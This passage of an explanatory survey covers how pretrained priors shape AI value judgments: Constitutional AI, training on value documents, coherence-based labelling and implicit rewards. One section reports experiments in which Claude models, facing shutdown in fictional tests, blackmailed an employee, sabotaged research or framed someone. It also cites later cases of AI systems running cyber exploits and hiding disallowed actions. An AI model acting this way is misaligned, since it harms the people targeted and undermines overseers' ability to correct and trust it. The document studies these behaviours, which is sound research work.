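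Zhang applied both stages of Constitutional AI to Llama 3 8B. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71 to 42 percent, while the average MT-Bench score fell from 6.05 to 5.46. The trained model also sometimes ended its responses by repeating phrases such as "Have a great day! :)", which Zhang traced to repeated emojis in the revisions used for fine-tuning. Training a model on its own revisions can teach it their habits of wording along with their moral corrections. GPT-4o supplied the preference labels in the second stage, so the drop in successful harmful requests doesn't show that a model this small can reliably apply a principle by itself.

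### Training on prose about values

Putting a principle in the prompt leaves the feedback model's weights unchanged and relies on its existing prior. Developers can also try to change the prior by training a model on documents and stories about values, with the same next-token loss as in pretraining. This is another native format, but instead of giving a verdict, the model learns which statements and actions to expect in text about, for example, an honest AI.

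In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic on older Claude models. Their main tests put a model in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. In the blackmail scenario, the model learns of an affair that it could use to stop an employee from shutting it down.

Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of chat, with no examples of the model using software tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that where this training had gaps, the model reverted to its pretraining prior, treating the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaving as AI characters in such stories often do. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one test when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

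The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations similar to those in the tests. They then tried examples that included ethical reasoning, and finally conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the model gave advice. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over the three kinds of dilemma.

| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
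|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| AI resists a similar temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice matched the best result from training on cases like the test, with about one twenty-eighth as much text, even though the advice never showed the AI facing a temptation of its own. It also gave the best overall result on a broader automated audit. Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on such separate audits, so a developer who relied on the original test would have overestimated how much that training helped.

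In another experiment, researchers trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. They added fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, then a small amount of ordinary chat training. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail and many described ordinary difficult conversations. The benefit of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning on tasks that targeted harmlessness.

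The document format seemed to help. When Kutasov and colleagues rewrote the same material as questions and answers in a chat, models learned the facts of the constitution less well. The researchers suggest that models get used to learning facts from documents during pretraining, while chat mostly teaches them how to use those facts. Training on chats about unfamiliar facts might even teach a model that the assistant makes things up.

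The model learned a description of Claude from the documents but didn't always apply it when presenting its own values. Even after this training, it answered "what does Claude think" differently from "what do you think".

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found much less transfer. Midtraining means training on selected documents between pretraining and the later stages. Training on documents about misaligned AIs made a model less aligned in settings close to those documents, but the effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. In more realistic chat and agent tests, a model trained on documents about aligned AIs scored about the same as one trained on documents about misaligned AIs.

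The two results may be compatible. Anthropic's documents explained a particular character and its reasons in detail, and its reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behaviour. OpenAI used a different model and different documents, and reasoning training does not necessarily reinforce the values in them. If that explains the different results, a prior changed by training on documents lasts mainly when later training supports it.

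Later incidents make it less likely that the measured improvements extend to every situation the models meet. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and have tried to cover up disallowed actions. The update appeared seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, by which time Anthropic had been using the newer methods on production models since Claude Opus 4.5. These incidents aren't a controlled comparison, so they don't contradict the measured improvements. Lindsey also writes that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to anticipate how training will shape alignment.

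### Constraining the prior or invoking it

When a principle agrees with the prior, the feedback model's choice is weak evidence about whether the principle's wording matters. Suppose that, with no principle in the prompt, the model prefers the gentle truth about the friend's novel with log-odds of 1.1. Adding "choose the less harmful reply" raises this to 1.3, but the model would have chosen the same reply without it. A more informative test is to ask for the reply that best protects the friend's feelings, even if it is untrue. If the log-odds fall to −1.5, the instruction has overridden the model's preference for honesty. If they fall only to 0.9, the prior still determines the choice.

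Kundu and colleagues provide partial evidence that a principle's wording can constrain the verdict. On the same self-identity questions and responses, specific principles did better than the general one, so the added detail changed some labels. But none of the principles required conduct that most people would condemn, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a principle strongly conflicts with the prior.

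For Anthropic's advice data, Claude first wrote each response under a general instruction encouraging it to follow the constitution, then rewrote it with the relevant section of the constitution to refer to. Training on the first versions left misbehaviour at 19 percent, while training on the rewritten ones reduced it to about 1 percent. The detailed text may have supplied something that the general instruction couldn't draw out of the model. Part of the gain could also come from the second attempt, and testing a rewrite without the constitution would help separate the two effects.

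The influence of a principle used to choose between responses also depends on how the responses differ. A preference model can't learn much about honesty from a pair in which both responses recommend the white lie. Kundu and colleagues trained better preference models on responses from a model with 6.4 billion parameters than on responses from one with 175 billion, and they suggest this was because the smaller model's responses were more varied.

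## Drawing value labels from the model without human labels

In Constitutional AI, the feedback model judged each pair of responses separately, using a principle that people had written. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) gave their models less guidance in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. They described the task in one sentence to models that had only been pretrained, and had them label thousands of items so that the labels were consistent with one another. They used no human labels, so nearly everything in the result came from the pretraining prior.

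### Labels that predict one another

The method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), turns every task into claims that are true or false. For two chatbot responses, the claim is that response A is more helpful and harmless than response B. If *D* is a set of claims *x* with labels *y*, ICM looks for the labels with the highest value of

$$U(D) = \alpha P(D) - I(D), \qquad P(D) = \sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i, D_{-i})$$

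*D*<sub>−i</sub> is the set of labelled claims without claim *i*. ICM puts this set in the prompt as examples, then reads the probability the model gives to claim *i*'s label. *P*(*D*) is high when one idea, such as honesty, lets the model predict each label from the rest. *I*(*D*) counts contradictions, and α sets the weight of predictability relative to contradictions.

Three claims are few enough to label by hand:

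1. The gentle truth about the friend's novel is better advice than the white lie.
2. The white lie is better advice than the gentle truth.
3. Admitting a mistake at work is better than hiding it.

Claims 1 and 2 can't both be true. *I*(*D*) counts a contradictory pair twice, once in each order, so labelling both claims true makes it equal to 2. Suppose the model gives the probabilities below and α is 50, the value Wen and colleagues started with.

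| Labels for claims 1, 2, 3 | Probability of each label given the others | *P*(*D*) | *I*(*D*) | *U*(*D*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, False, True | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 | −0.43 | 0 | −21.7 |
| False, True, False | 0.7, 0.7, 0.4 | −1.63 | 0 | −81.5 |
| False, True, True | 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 | −3.04 | 0 | −151.8 |
| True, True, True | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | −0.15 | 2 | −9.7 |

The top row favours honesty throughout, and the next favours concealment throughout. Neither contains a contradiction, so logic alone gives no reason to choose one over the other. Honesty is preferred only because of what the model associates with the word "better".

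The last row scores highest, although it is useless. After two "True" labels, the model gives another "True" a high probability, and the contradiction lowers the score by only two points. ICM therefore has a separate repair step, which tries the consistent ways to label a contradictory pair and keeps the highest-scoring one. Here it would return the top row. When Wen and colleagues removed the consistency checks, the search almost always ended with the same label on every comparison of chatbot responses.

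A real dataset has too many possible labellings to compare, so ICM uses a search inspired by simulated annealing, which accepts some bad steps early on to avoid getting stuck. It starts with random labels for about eight claims. At each step it picks a claim, gives it the label the model rates most probable given the other labels, repairs contradictions and recomputes *U*. If *U* rises, ICM keeps the new labels. If *U* falls, ICM keeps them with probability exp(Δ/*T*), where Δ is the change in *U* and the temperature *T* starts at 10 and decreases. Labels that lower *U* by 5 have a 61 percent chance of being kept at the first step and about a 2 percent chance after a thousand steps. The search can relabel claims, so it can correct early mistakes. Even when all the starting labels were wrong, accuracy on one task fell only moderately.

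### Results against correct labels and crowd labels

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on the labels that ICM produced and compared them with models fine-tuned on other labels. The models judged whether answers to questions that invite common misconceptions were correct (TruthfulQA), whether solutions to word problems were correct (GSM8K), and which of two responses was more helpful and harmless (Alpaca). The table gives percent accuracy.

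| Source of the training labels | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | about 60 | about 48 | about 50 |
| Answer key | 92.0 | 78.1 | – |
| Crowdworkers | – | – | 65.5 |
| GPT-4o | 81.9 | 75.1 | 65.2 |
| ICM | 90.9 | 77.0 | 68.0 |

ICM's labels were nearly as good for training as correct ones, even though the same pretrained models barely beat guessing when asked directly. On Alpaca, ICM's labels were better than human labels. Each human training label there came from one person, while the correct answer was the majority vote of four people. The result therefore shows that labels based on the pretrained model's idea of a helpful response are slightly better than individual opinions for training a model to predict a majority vote. It doesn't show that the model understands helpfulness better than people do.

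ICM's labels also contain errors, and the errors follow a pattern. Wen and colleagues made a second set of labels with the same accuracy but with errors placed at random. When they put labelled examples in the prompt, without any fine-tuning, the models did better with ICM's labels than with the random-error labels. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels better fit the model's understanding of the task. However, patterned errors can add up when a policy trains on the judge's verdicts, as Raychev and colleagues' calculation showed.

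The method can also draw out a model's ability to do a task better than people. Asked which of two blog posts was written by a man, human annotators were right 60 percent of the time. A model trained on ICM's labels was right about 80 percent of the time, the same as a model trained on correct labels.

For a larger test, the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet labelled 5,000 pairs of responses according to which was more helpful, harmless and honest. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained model on these labels to make one reward model, and used production-grade human labels to make another. They then trained an assistant with each. The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code, where Wen and colleagues suspect the human labels were better.

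The scores came from a production reward model based on Claude 4 Opus. A scorer from the same family may share the prior under test, which was also the problem with Gold in the story experiment. On the fixed pairs of RewardBench, the reward model trained without human labels was 79 percent accurate. It beat a reward model trained on 512 human labels by 6 percent but did worse than one trained on 5,000.

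### Concepts the model doesn't reach for

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM was bound to fail. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun, and made pairs of poems in which only one mentions the sun. That poem was always the right choice, but the task was described only as choosing the better poem, and ICM did no better than guessing.

They explain this by salience. A concept is salient if the model readily uses it to make sense of the task, and the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. Honesty and harm are probably salient in most questions about advice, but the customs of a small community may not be. A developer whose users hold an unusual view of white lies would get labels that reflect the usual view and look just as orderly.

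Much of ICM's benefit may come from showing the model what kind of task it faces. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues put examples with random labels in the prompt. This alone closed 53 to 93 percent of the gap between asking the model directly and giving it many correctly labelled examples. The most useful parts of ICM were the consistency checks and the reuse of one round's predictions as examples in the next. Shrivastava and colleagues also point out that the usual test sets are convenient, with about as many true claims as false ones, a definite answer for every claim, and no feature more salient than the truth.

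In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) ran tests without these conveniences. They tested a method related to ICM that takes less compute, and several methods that look for a "truth" direction in the model's hidden states. One dataset labeled political statements for both factual correctness and political leaning, and the two labels were unrelated. With a prompt about factual correctness, every method except one kind of ensemble still produced labels that matched political leaning better than correctness.

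They also modified the GSM8K solutions. When the prompt had a character agree with a randomly chosen solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When they changed the tense of a solution instead, accuracy mostly stayed within 2 points of the original. The methods seem to follow whichever feature stands out most to the model, and a character's agreement stands out more than tense.

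Another test mixed mathematical solutions with political claims that have no agreed answer. A good method would give the solutions very high or very low scores and leave the political claims in the middle. Canavan and colleagues measured how much of the spread in scores came from the mathematics. A share of 50 percent would mean the method was equally confident on both, and no method that worked without labels for the task reached 60 percent. They acknowledge that the mixture is artificial. The result still matters for value judgments, because a developer couldn't tell from a confident label on the friend's novel whether the question has a settled answer.

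### Coherence as simplicity

None of this explains why labels that fit together should be correct. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory. They define the coherence of a set of answers by going through the questions in any order and adding up the log-probability of each answer given the earlier ones:

$$\chi = \sum_n \log_2 p(a_n \mid a_1, \ldots, a_{n-1})$$

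ICM predicts each label from all the others, while each term in this sum uses only the earlier answers. Under the theory's assumptions, the sum equals the log-probability of the whole set, and −χ is the number of bits needed to encode the answers using the model's predictions. More coherent answers are therefore simpler by the model's standards, in that they take fewer bits to encode.

The most coherent set of answers doesn't always contain the most popular answer to each question. In their example, 30 percent of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and everyone else is split evenly over four combinations of other sauces, with 17.5 percent each. Mayonnaise is less popular than mustard on burgers, where mustard has 35 percent, and less popular than ketchup on fries. But mayonnaise on both is the more coherent set because it takes 1.74 bits to describe, while mustard on burgers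 and ketchup on fries takes 2.51.

Statisticians often penalise complicated hypotheses so that a learner doesn't fit its few labels by accident, a practice called regularisation. Qiu and colleagues prove that coherence can serve as the penalty. With *N* labelled examples, and with probability 1 − δ, a set of answers has an accuracy on all questions that differs from its accuracy on the labelled ones by at most

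$$\sqrt{\frac{-2\chi + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

With 1,000 labels and δ at 0.05, the limit is 15 percentage points for answers that take 20 bits and 32 points for answers that take 100.

The number of bits depends on the model that does the predicting, which serves as the prior. Qiu and colleagues prove that a guarantee on worst-case accuracy is strongest when this prior is as close as possible to the distribution that the true answers come from. They argue that a pretrained model is the best available approximation of that distribution. They note that a stronger guarantee may not improve results in practice, and they haven't compared coherence with other penalties.

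In a small experiment, Qiu and colleagues asked GPT-5 for honest solutions to hard mathematics problems and for deliberately wrong but convincing ones. A model with 0.6 billion parameters assigned higher probabilities to the deceptive solutions when it evaluated each one separately. When they measured how much related solutions helped predict one another, the honest ones scored higher. A deceptive solution that looks plausible alone may fit badly with other solutions on the same topic.

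A prior trained on a great deal of correct mathematics plausibly meets the theory's condition for mathematics, but it is unclear what the "true distribution" is for values. Pretraining approximates it well if it is what people write, but nobody knows how close the corpus comes to what people would endorse after careful thought, or to what is right.

Qiu and colleagues consider the worry that coherence could lead to a consistent but false system, such as a conspiracy theory. They answer that the pretrained prior already makes most such systems improbable, and that people came to see slavery as wrong because it was inconsistent with universal human rights. But that inconsistency only counts against slavery if the prior gives universal rights some weight. For a model trained on the writings of a slaveholding society, a system that made an exception for enslaved people might have been simpler.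 Qiu and colleagues leave open whether the prior and other evidence are enough to single out one best system.

### Judging research proposals

Research judgment also has no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher prefers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals to which the same researcher confidently gave clearly different scores.

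The best model in the August 2026 tests, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels on 60 percent of pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree on 77 percent. Each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and the other models' scores were not above chance by more than that margin.

The cause is not established. The models may lack a salient concept of good safety research, since little of the text they learned from compares proposals. However, Fable 5 scored 69 percent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If both figures come from the same runs, it got only about 4 of the other 18 pairs right, which suggests a bias rather than ignorance. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question in the prompt, despite instructions not to. Removing the question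 raised accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. Models could easily have learned to attend to the prompt during instruction tuning, so the result is weak evidence about pretraining alone.

The human labels may also be a cause. Before filtering and discussion, researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time, so there may be little shared taste for a model to learn. They also had only about six minutes to give each proposal its first scores. One reader of the LessWrong announcement doubted that either the people or the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

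### What a plausible author would say

A deeper objection is that even a model that predicts text perfectly gives the continuation a plausible author would write, which may be neither true nor good. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Alignment: Do what I would have wanted you to do* gives the example of blueprints for a working fusion power plant. Nobody knows how to build one, so any blueprints online are fictional or wrong, and a good predictor would produce more like them. Another commenter applies the same argument to the work people would want from an advanced aligned AI.

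Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans first used TruthfulQA to demonstrate this problem. When they introduced it in 2021, the largest models they tested were generally the least truthful, because a model that is better at predicting web text is also better at predicting the popular mistakes in it.

ICM's 90.9 percent accuracy on TruthfulQA weakens the objection. A pretrained model that might repeat a misconception in ordinary text could still sort misconceptions from facts when the labels had to fit together. Shrivastava and colleagues caution that some of this accuracy might be due to leakage, meaning that information about the correct answers reached the method by accident. The model may also have predicted the labels a careful fact-checker would give, which are correct for well-known misconceptions. Shrivastava and colleagues expect that such methods may fail where people hold a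 wrong belief consistently and prominently, because then the fact-checker is wrong too.

With values, it matters even more who the author is. An advice columnist, a novelist and an old friend might all answer the question about the dull novel differently, and each could be consistent. The prompt and the corpus determine which of them the model predicts.

Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) draws a more hopeful conclusion from models' grasp of human values. It examines a long-standing warning from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that human values are too complex to write down as a goal for an AI. In one of their stories, someone wishes for their mother to be far from a burning building, and the wish comes true in a way that harms her. Barnett argues that GPT-4 had made this part of the problem look easier, because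 people could ask it whether an outcome was good and get an answer about as reliable as an average person's. They could use the answer because it came as text, whereas a system that merely understood values might lie or stay silent.

In Barnett's account, MIRI's researchers reply that the hard part was always getting an AI to care about human values, not getting it to understand them. Barnett quotes a MIRI research agenda that compares this with contraception. People know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but the knowledge gives them no reason to avoid contraceptives. Barnett agrees that GPT-4's answers don't show that it cares, but maintains that MIRI had said both specifying values and getting an AI to pursue them were hard, and that progress on specification should count.

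A reward model only has to score responses, so its knowledge of human values is useful even if no model adopts those values. The policy trained on its scores, however, may learn whatever earns a high score without adopting the values behind it. ICM and similar methods address only how to specify values, and only for concepts the model already has.

In *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* (2023), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed a way to choose deliberately whose value judgments a language model predicts. Chatbots already have to decide whether to refuse a request for a racist joke or how to discuss abortion, and Leike expected later systems to face harder questions, such as which research to pursue or which drugs are safe to approve. He wanted small groups of ordinary people to deliberate on such questions with help from AI. Developers would then train a language model on records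 of these deliberations and have it simulate a similar one when a new question came up.

The model would still predict what someone would say, but people would have chosen whose answers it predicts. The records could also teach it a view that pretraining didn't make salient, if the groups had expressed it. On questions very different from those the groups had discussed, the simulated participants would again depend on the pretraining prior. Developers could test for this by holding back some questions, putting them to new groups and comparing the real conclusions with the simulated ones.

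## The probability of a response as its reward

The judges described so far read a response and then answer a question about it. A developer can also leave out the question and base the reward on the probability the model assigns to the response. This way of posing a judgment is the closest to pretraining, because the model only predicts the text of the response.

### Deriving the implicit reward

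The derivation starts from reward training with a penalty for leaving a reference model π<sub>ref</sub>, which is normally the model π as it was before training. For a prompt *x*, training tries to maximise the average of the reward minus the penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Let π* be the distribution from the Bayesian reading of this training, which multiplies each reference probability by exp(*r*/β) and divides by the sum *Z*(*x*). Substituting it turns the expression into

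$$\beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The remaining average is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the best possible result, and solving its formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute *Z*(*x*), because it sums over every possible response. But it is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from another, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains. The first term on the right is the implicit reward.

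Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned this result into a training method, the DPO of the story experiments. It puts the implicit reward into the usual loss on a preferred response *y*<sup>+</sup> and a rejected one *y*<sup>−</sup>:

$$-\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

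Minimising this loss trains the chatbot directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The finished chatbot also serves as a reward model, since anyone with both sets of weights can compute the ratio.

With β = 1, a reply that advises telling the friend gently that the novel was dull has a reward of ln 3, or 1.10, if training raises its probability from 0.02 to 0.06. A paraphrase has a reward of −0.41 if the same training lowers its probability from 0.03 to 0.02. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the first wording an 82 percent chance of being preferred to the second, although both give the same advice.

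At the start of training, π and π<sub>ref</sub> are the same model, so every response has an implicit reward of zero. By contrast, the probability of a verdict token can be higher for honest responses even before the model is trained on any labels. The pretraining prior still matters for implicit rewards, because it influences how training on a label for one response changes the probabilities of others.

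The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the implicit reward is also a sum over tokens, as *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) shows. Some developers use this to score each step of a solution after training only on labels for whole solutions. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out that this training fits the total reward, although developers use the step rewards. For example, step rewards of 3 and −2 fit a total of 1 just as well as 0.5 and 0.5. The ratio can also compare two different base models, as *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* does with Llama and Gemma.

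### A reward without preference labels

DPO needs preference labels. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, argue that any model trained on next-token prediction already contains a reward, which they call the endogenous reward.

The argument uses inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour, rather than for the best behaviour under a given reward. Here the behaviour is human-written text. The state is the text so far, each next token is an action, and adding that token fully determines the next state.

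One method for the inverse problem searches for Q-values, which estimate the reward from an action plus everything that can follow it. Li and colleagues show that with text, the method's objective is the same as the next-token objective, with Q-values in place of logits. The logits of a trained model therefore already solve it. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves a similar equivalence for supervised fine-tuning. Working backwards from the logits gives a reward for each token *a* in state *s*, where *s*′ is the text after adding *a*:

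$$\hat r(s, a) = \alpha \ln \hat\pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \alpha \ln \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$$

*V* is the expected reward from a given point on, according to the model, and α sets how much randomness the theory allows in the writers' choices. Suppose α is 1 and a reply has two tokens with log-probabilities of −1 and −2. If *V* is 5 at the start, 3 after the first token and 0 at the end, each token earns a reward of 1. The total reward of 2 is the reply's log-probability, −3, plus the starting value, 5. The intermediate values always cancel, so the total ranks the replies to a prompt by log-probability alone.

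Li and colleagues also prove that a model retrained by reinforcement learning on this reward has a better error bound than the original model. Let *H* be the length of a response in tokens and ε the largest error in the original model's log-probabilities. The original model's shortfall under the true reward is at most proportional to *H*²ε, because one bad token can lead to text where further mistakes are likely. The retrained model's is at most proportional to *H*ε. If *H* is 100 and ε is 0.001, the bounds are 10 and 0.1, ignoring constants, on a scale where a perfect response could score 100. These are worst cases, so the theorem doesn't show that every retrained model improves.

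The proof also makes strong assumptions. Its ε covers every token after every possible text, including text unlike anything in the corpus, where a model could be badly wrong. It assumes that reinforcement learning finds the best possible policy. Most importantly for values, it assumes that the writers were already behaving almost as well as the true reward allows. If people online mostly praise their friends' dull novels, the reward that best explains their behaviour favours praise, even if they wouldn't defend the habit on reflection.

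### Results, and a discount that the theory lacks

Li and colleagues tested the reward on RM-Bench with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They compared it with trained reward models and with Qwen answering Yes or No about each response without written reasons. The table gives percent accuracy. In "hard" pairs, the wrong response looks more impressive because of its length and formatting.

| Reward | Chat | Mathematics | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Average |
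|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 86.9 | 49.4 | 70.2 |
| Untrained Yes/No verdict | 60.1 | 58.5 | 70.7 | 57.8 | 64.6 |
| Skywork scalar head, 8B | 69.5 | 60.6 | 89.0 | 46.6 | 70.1 |

Matching a trained reward model's average is impressive for a method that uses no preference labels of its own. But the scalar heads trained on the HelpSteer3 comparisons reached up to 82.4, though they started from a much larger model. On the hard pairs, the endogenous reward did no better than guessing and lost its advantage over the Yes/No verdict. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had also been instruction-tuned, so the scores don't show what pretraining alone provides.

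The tested reward differs from the one in the theory because Li and colleagues gave later tokens less weight. In most experiments they multiplied each token's reward by 0.95 for every token before it, which puts 90 percent of the total weight on the first 45 tokens. On RM-Bench the factor was 0.93, with a minimum weight of 0.03. With discounting, the intermediate values of *V* no longer cancel, so the total no longer ranks replies by log-probability. The total also depends on the overall level of the logits, which next-token training leaves undetermined because adding the same number to every logit changes no probability. The theorems therefore don't explain the accuracy of the discounted reward.

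### What a model can learn from its own probabilities

A reward computed entirely from a model's predictions gives that model no new information about which responses are good. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves a general version of this, showing that the logarithm of the observed behaviour's probabilities solves the inverse problem. This logarithm differs from the true reward only by a "shaping" term, like the *V* terms above, that doesn't affect which behaviour is best.

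If developers train on the endogenous reward with a bonus of weight α for randomness, the highest-scoring model is the one they started with. Without the bonus, training moves all the probability onto the most likely response. This can help when a model usually gives the right step the most probability but sometimes samples a wrong one. It can also change what advice the model gives. Suppose a model recommends the gentle truth 60 percent of the time, in 60 wordings with a probability of 1 percent each, and the white lie 40 percent of the time, in 10 wordings with a probability of 4 percent each. Every wording of the white lie is more likely than any wording of the truth, so training without the bonus would make the model recommend the white lie every time.

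Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own endogenous reward, which raised its average on five mathematics benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8 percent. The largest gain was on Minerva, from 12.1 to 22.8 percent. In one example, the original model ended a failed solution with Python code and invented output, while the trained model solved the problem concisely. They compared the trained model only with the original, so the gain might come partly from tidier endings or less random sampling. They also show that, in theory, repeating the process adds nothing, because the new model is already optimal for the reward it contains.

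The prompt can supply new information. Li and colleagues gave the model system prompts for four fields and tested each prompt on preferences from all four. The reward agreed with 76.9 percent of the academic preferences under the academic prompt, but only 30.4 percent under the entertainment prompt. Li and colleagues also propose using a larger model's endogenous reward to teach a smaller model, which could give the smaller model new information.

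They warn that a model may reward itself for outputs that fit its learned patterns but are false or harmful, and they suggest occasional corrections from people or rules. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LC-ERD*, make the related criticism that the reward follows statistical likelihood and not logical validity. In their tests with a 72-billion-parameter model, the reward raised the MATH score from 46.2 to 53.9 percent, while a generative verifier raised it to 56.8. They were promoting a competing method, so the comparison is not neutral.

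### Does judging suffer from having to generate?

Rafailov and colleagues left open how well DPO generalises to unfamiliar data compared with a separate reward model. Later studies often found implicit rewards less accurate than scalar heads. One proposed explanation was that raising the implicit reward of a correct response also raises its probability. The model therefore seems to have to learn to write correct responses as well as recognise them, and writing them is often harder.

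Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward can place every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin δ even if the total probability of correct responses grows by no more than a factor of exp(δ/β). With β = 1 and δ = 1.1, that factor is about 3. If the reference model writes a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the trained model could rank every correct answer above every incorrect one and still write a correct answer only about three times in a billion.

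They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. They trained a model with a billion parameters on 1,000 networks of ten points, each paired with a valid route and an invalid one. On new networks, the implicit reward picked the valid route 99.3 percent of the time, and the scalar head did so 98.0 percent of the time. When asked to write routes, the model with the implicit reward produced no valid ones.

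Razin and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to test two other explanations for the difference between implicit rewards and scalar heads. An implicit reward uses the hidden states at every token of a response, while a scalar head normally uses only the last one, so they trained a scalar head on the average of all the hidden states. They also trained an implicit reward without subtracting the reference model's log probability. The difference remained in both cases.

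### Why a paraphrase can lose

Their own explanation comes from working out how one training step on a labelled pair changes the reward of some other response. For the calculation, they keep the network fixed and train only the last layer. With a scalar head, the change is proportional to

$$h_{\text{new}} \cdot (h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}})$$

The words of the new response affect its reward only through its hidden state. If pretraining has given two phrasings of the same advice similar hidden states, training on a favorable label for one raises the reward of both.

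With an implicit reward, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new response and one from a labelled response. For a token *v* in the new response and a token *w* in the chosen one, the similarity of the hidden states before them is multiplied by

$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[v = w] - p_w(v) - p_v(w) + \sum_t p_v(t)\, p_w(t)$$

Here *p<sub>v</sub>* and *p<sub>w</sub>* are the model's next-token probabilities at the two places, and the first term is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 if they differ. Suppose that at both places "sure" and "certainly" each have a probability of 0.4, and many rare words share the rest. If the chosen response and the new one both use "sure", ρ is about 1 − 0.8 + 0.32, or 0.52. If the new one uses "certainly" instead, ρ is about −0.48. The label pushes the synonym down almost as hard as it pushes the original word up, because the two are alternatives for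 the same place in the sentence. The effect is strongest for good synonyms, since they are likely in the same contexts.

The clearest case is a single-token response, where training changes only the rows of the output layer for tokens that appear in the labelled responses. If "absolutely" and "nope" never appear in those responses, the difference between their rewards stays at zero. Razin and colleagues prove that accuracy on such pairs stays at 50 percent no matter how long training lasts. A scalar head can rank the two words correctly if their hidden states resemble those of "yes" and "no".

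To test the prediction on full sentences, they used prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. The preferred responses agreed (e.g. "A truthful reply is yes"), and the rejected ones disagreed (e.g. "My judgement: never"). This time they trained the whole network. Both kinds of reward were 100 percent accurate on the original sentences. On paraphrases such as "My response would be absolutely" and "I lean toward nope", the scalar heads stayed at 100 percent, while the implicit rewards fell to about 2 percent.

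Guessing would have given 50 percent, so the labels had taught the implicit rewards to prefer the wrong answer when the responses were paraphrased. Yet the models already contained the information needed to rank the pairs correctly. Before any reward training, a direction computed from the hidden states of the training responses correctly ranked all of the paraphrased pairs in instruction-tuned models and about 97 percent in models with only pretraining. The setup is artificial, with eight stock sentences in training, but it shows that an implicit reward can fail to use what the network learned about meaning in pretraining.

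### New wording and new subjects

Razin and colleagues then trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary preference data, using either 2,000 chat comparisons from UltraFeedback or 1,000 comparisons of mathematical solutions. They also trained verdict-token models, which answer Yes or No about one response without giving reasons. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Trained on | Tested on | Scalar head | Verdict token | Implicit reward |
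|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar chat | 75.2 | 71.4 | 64.6 |
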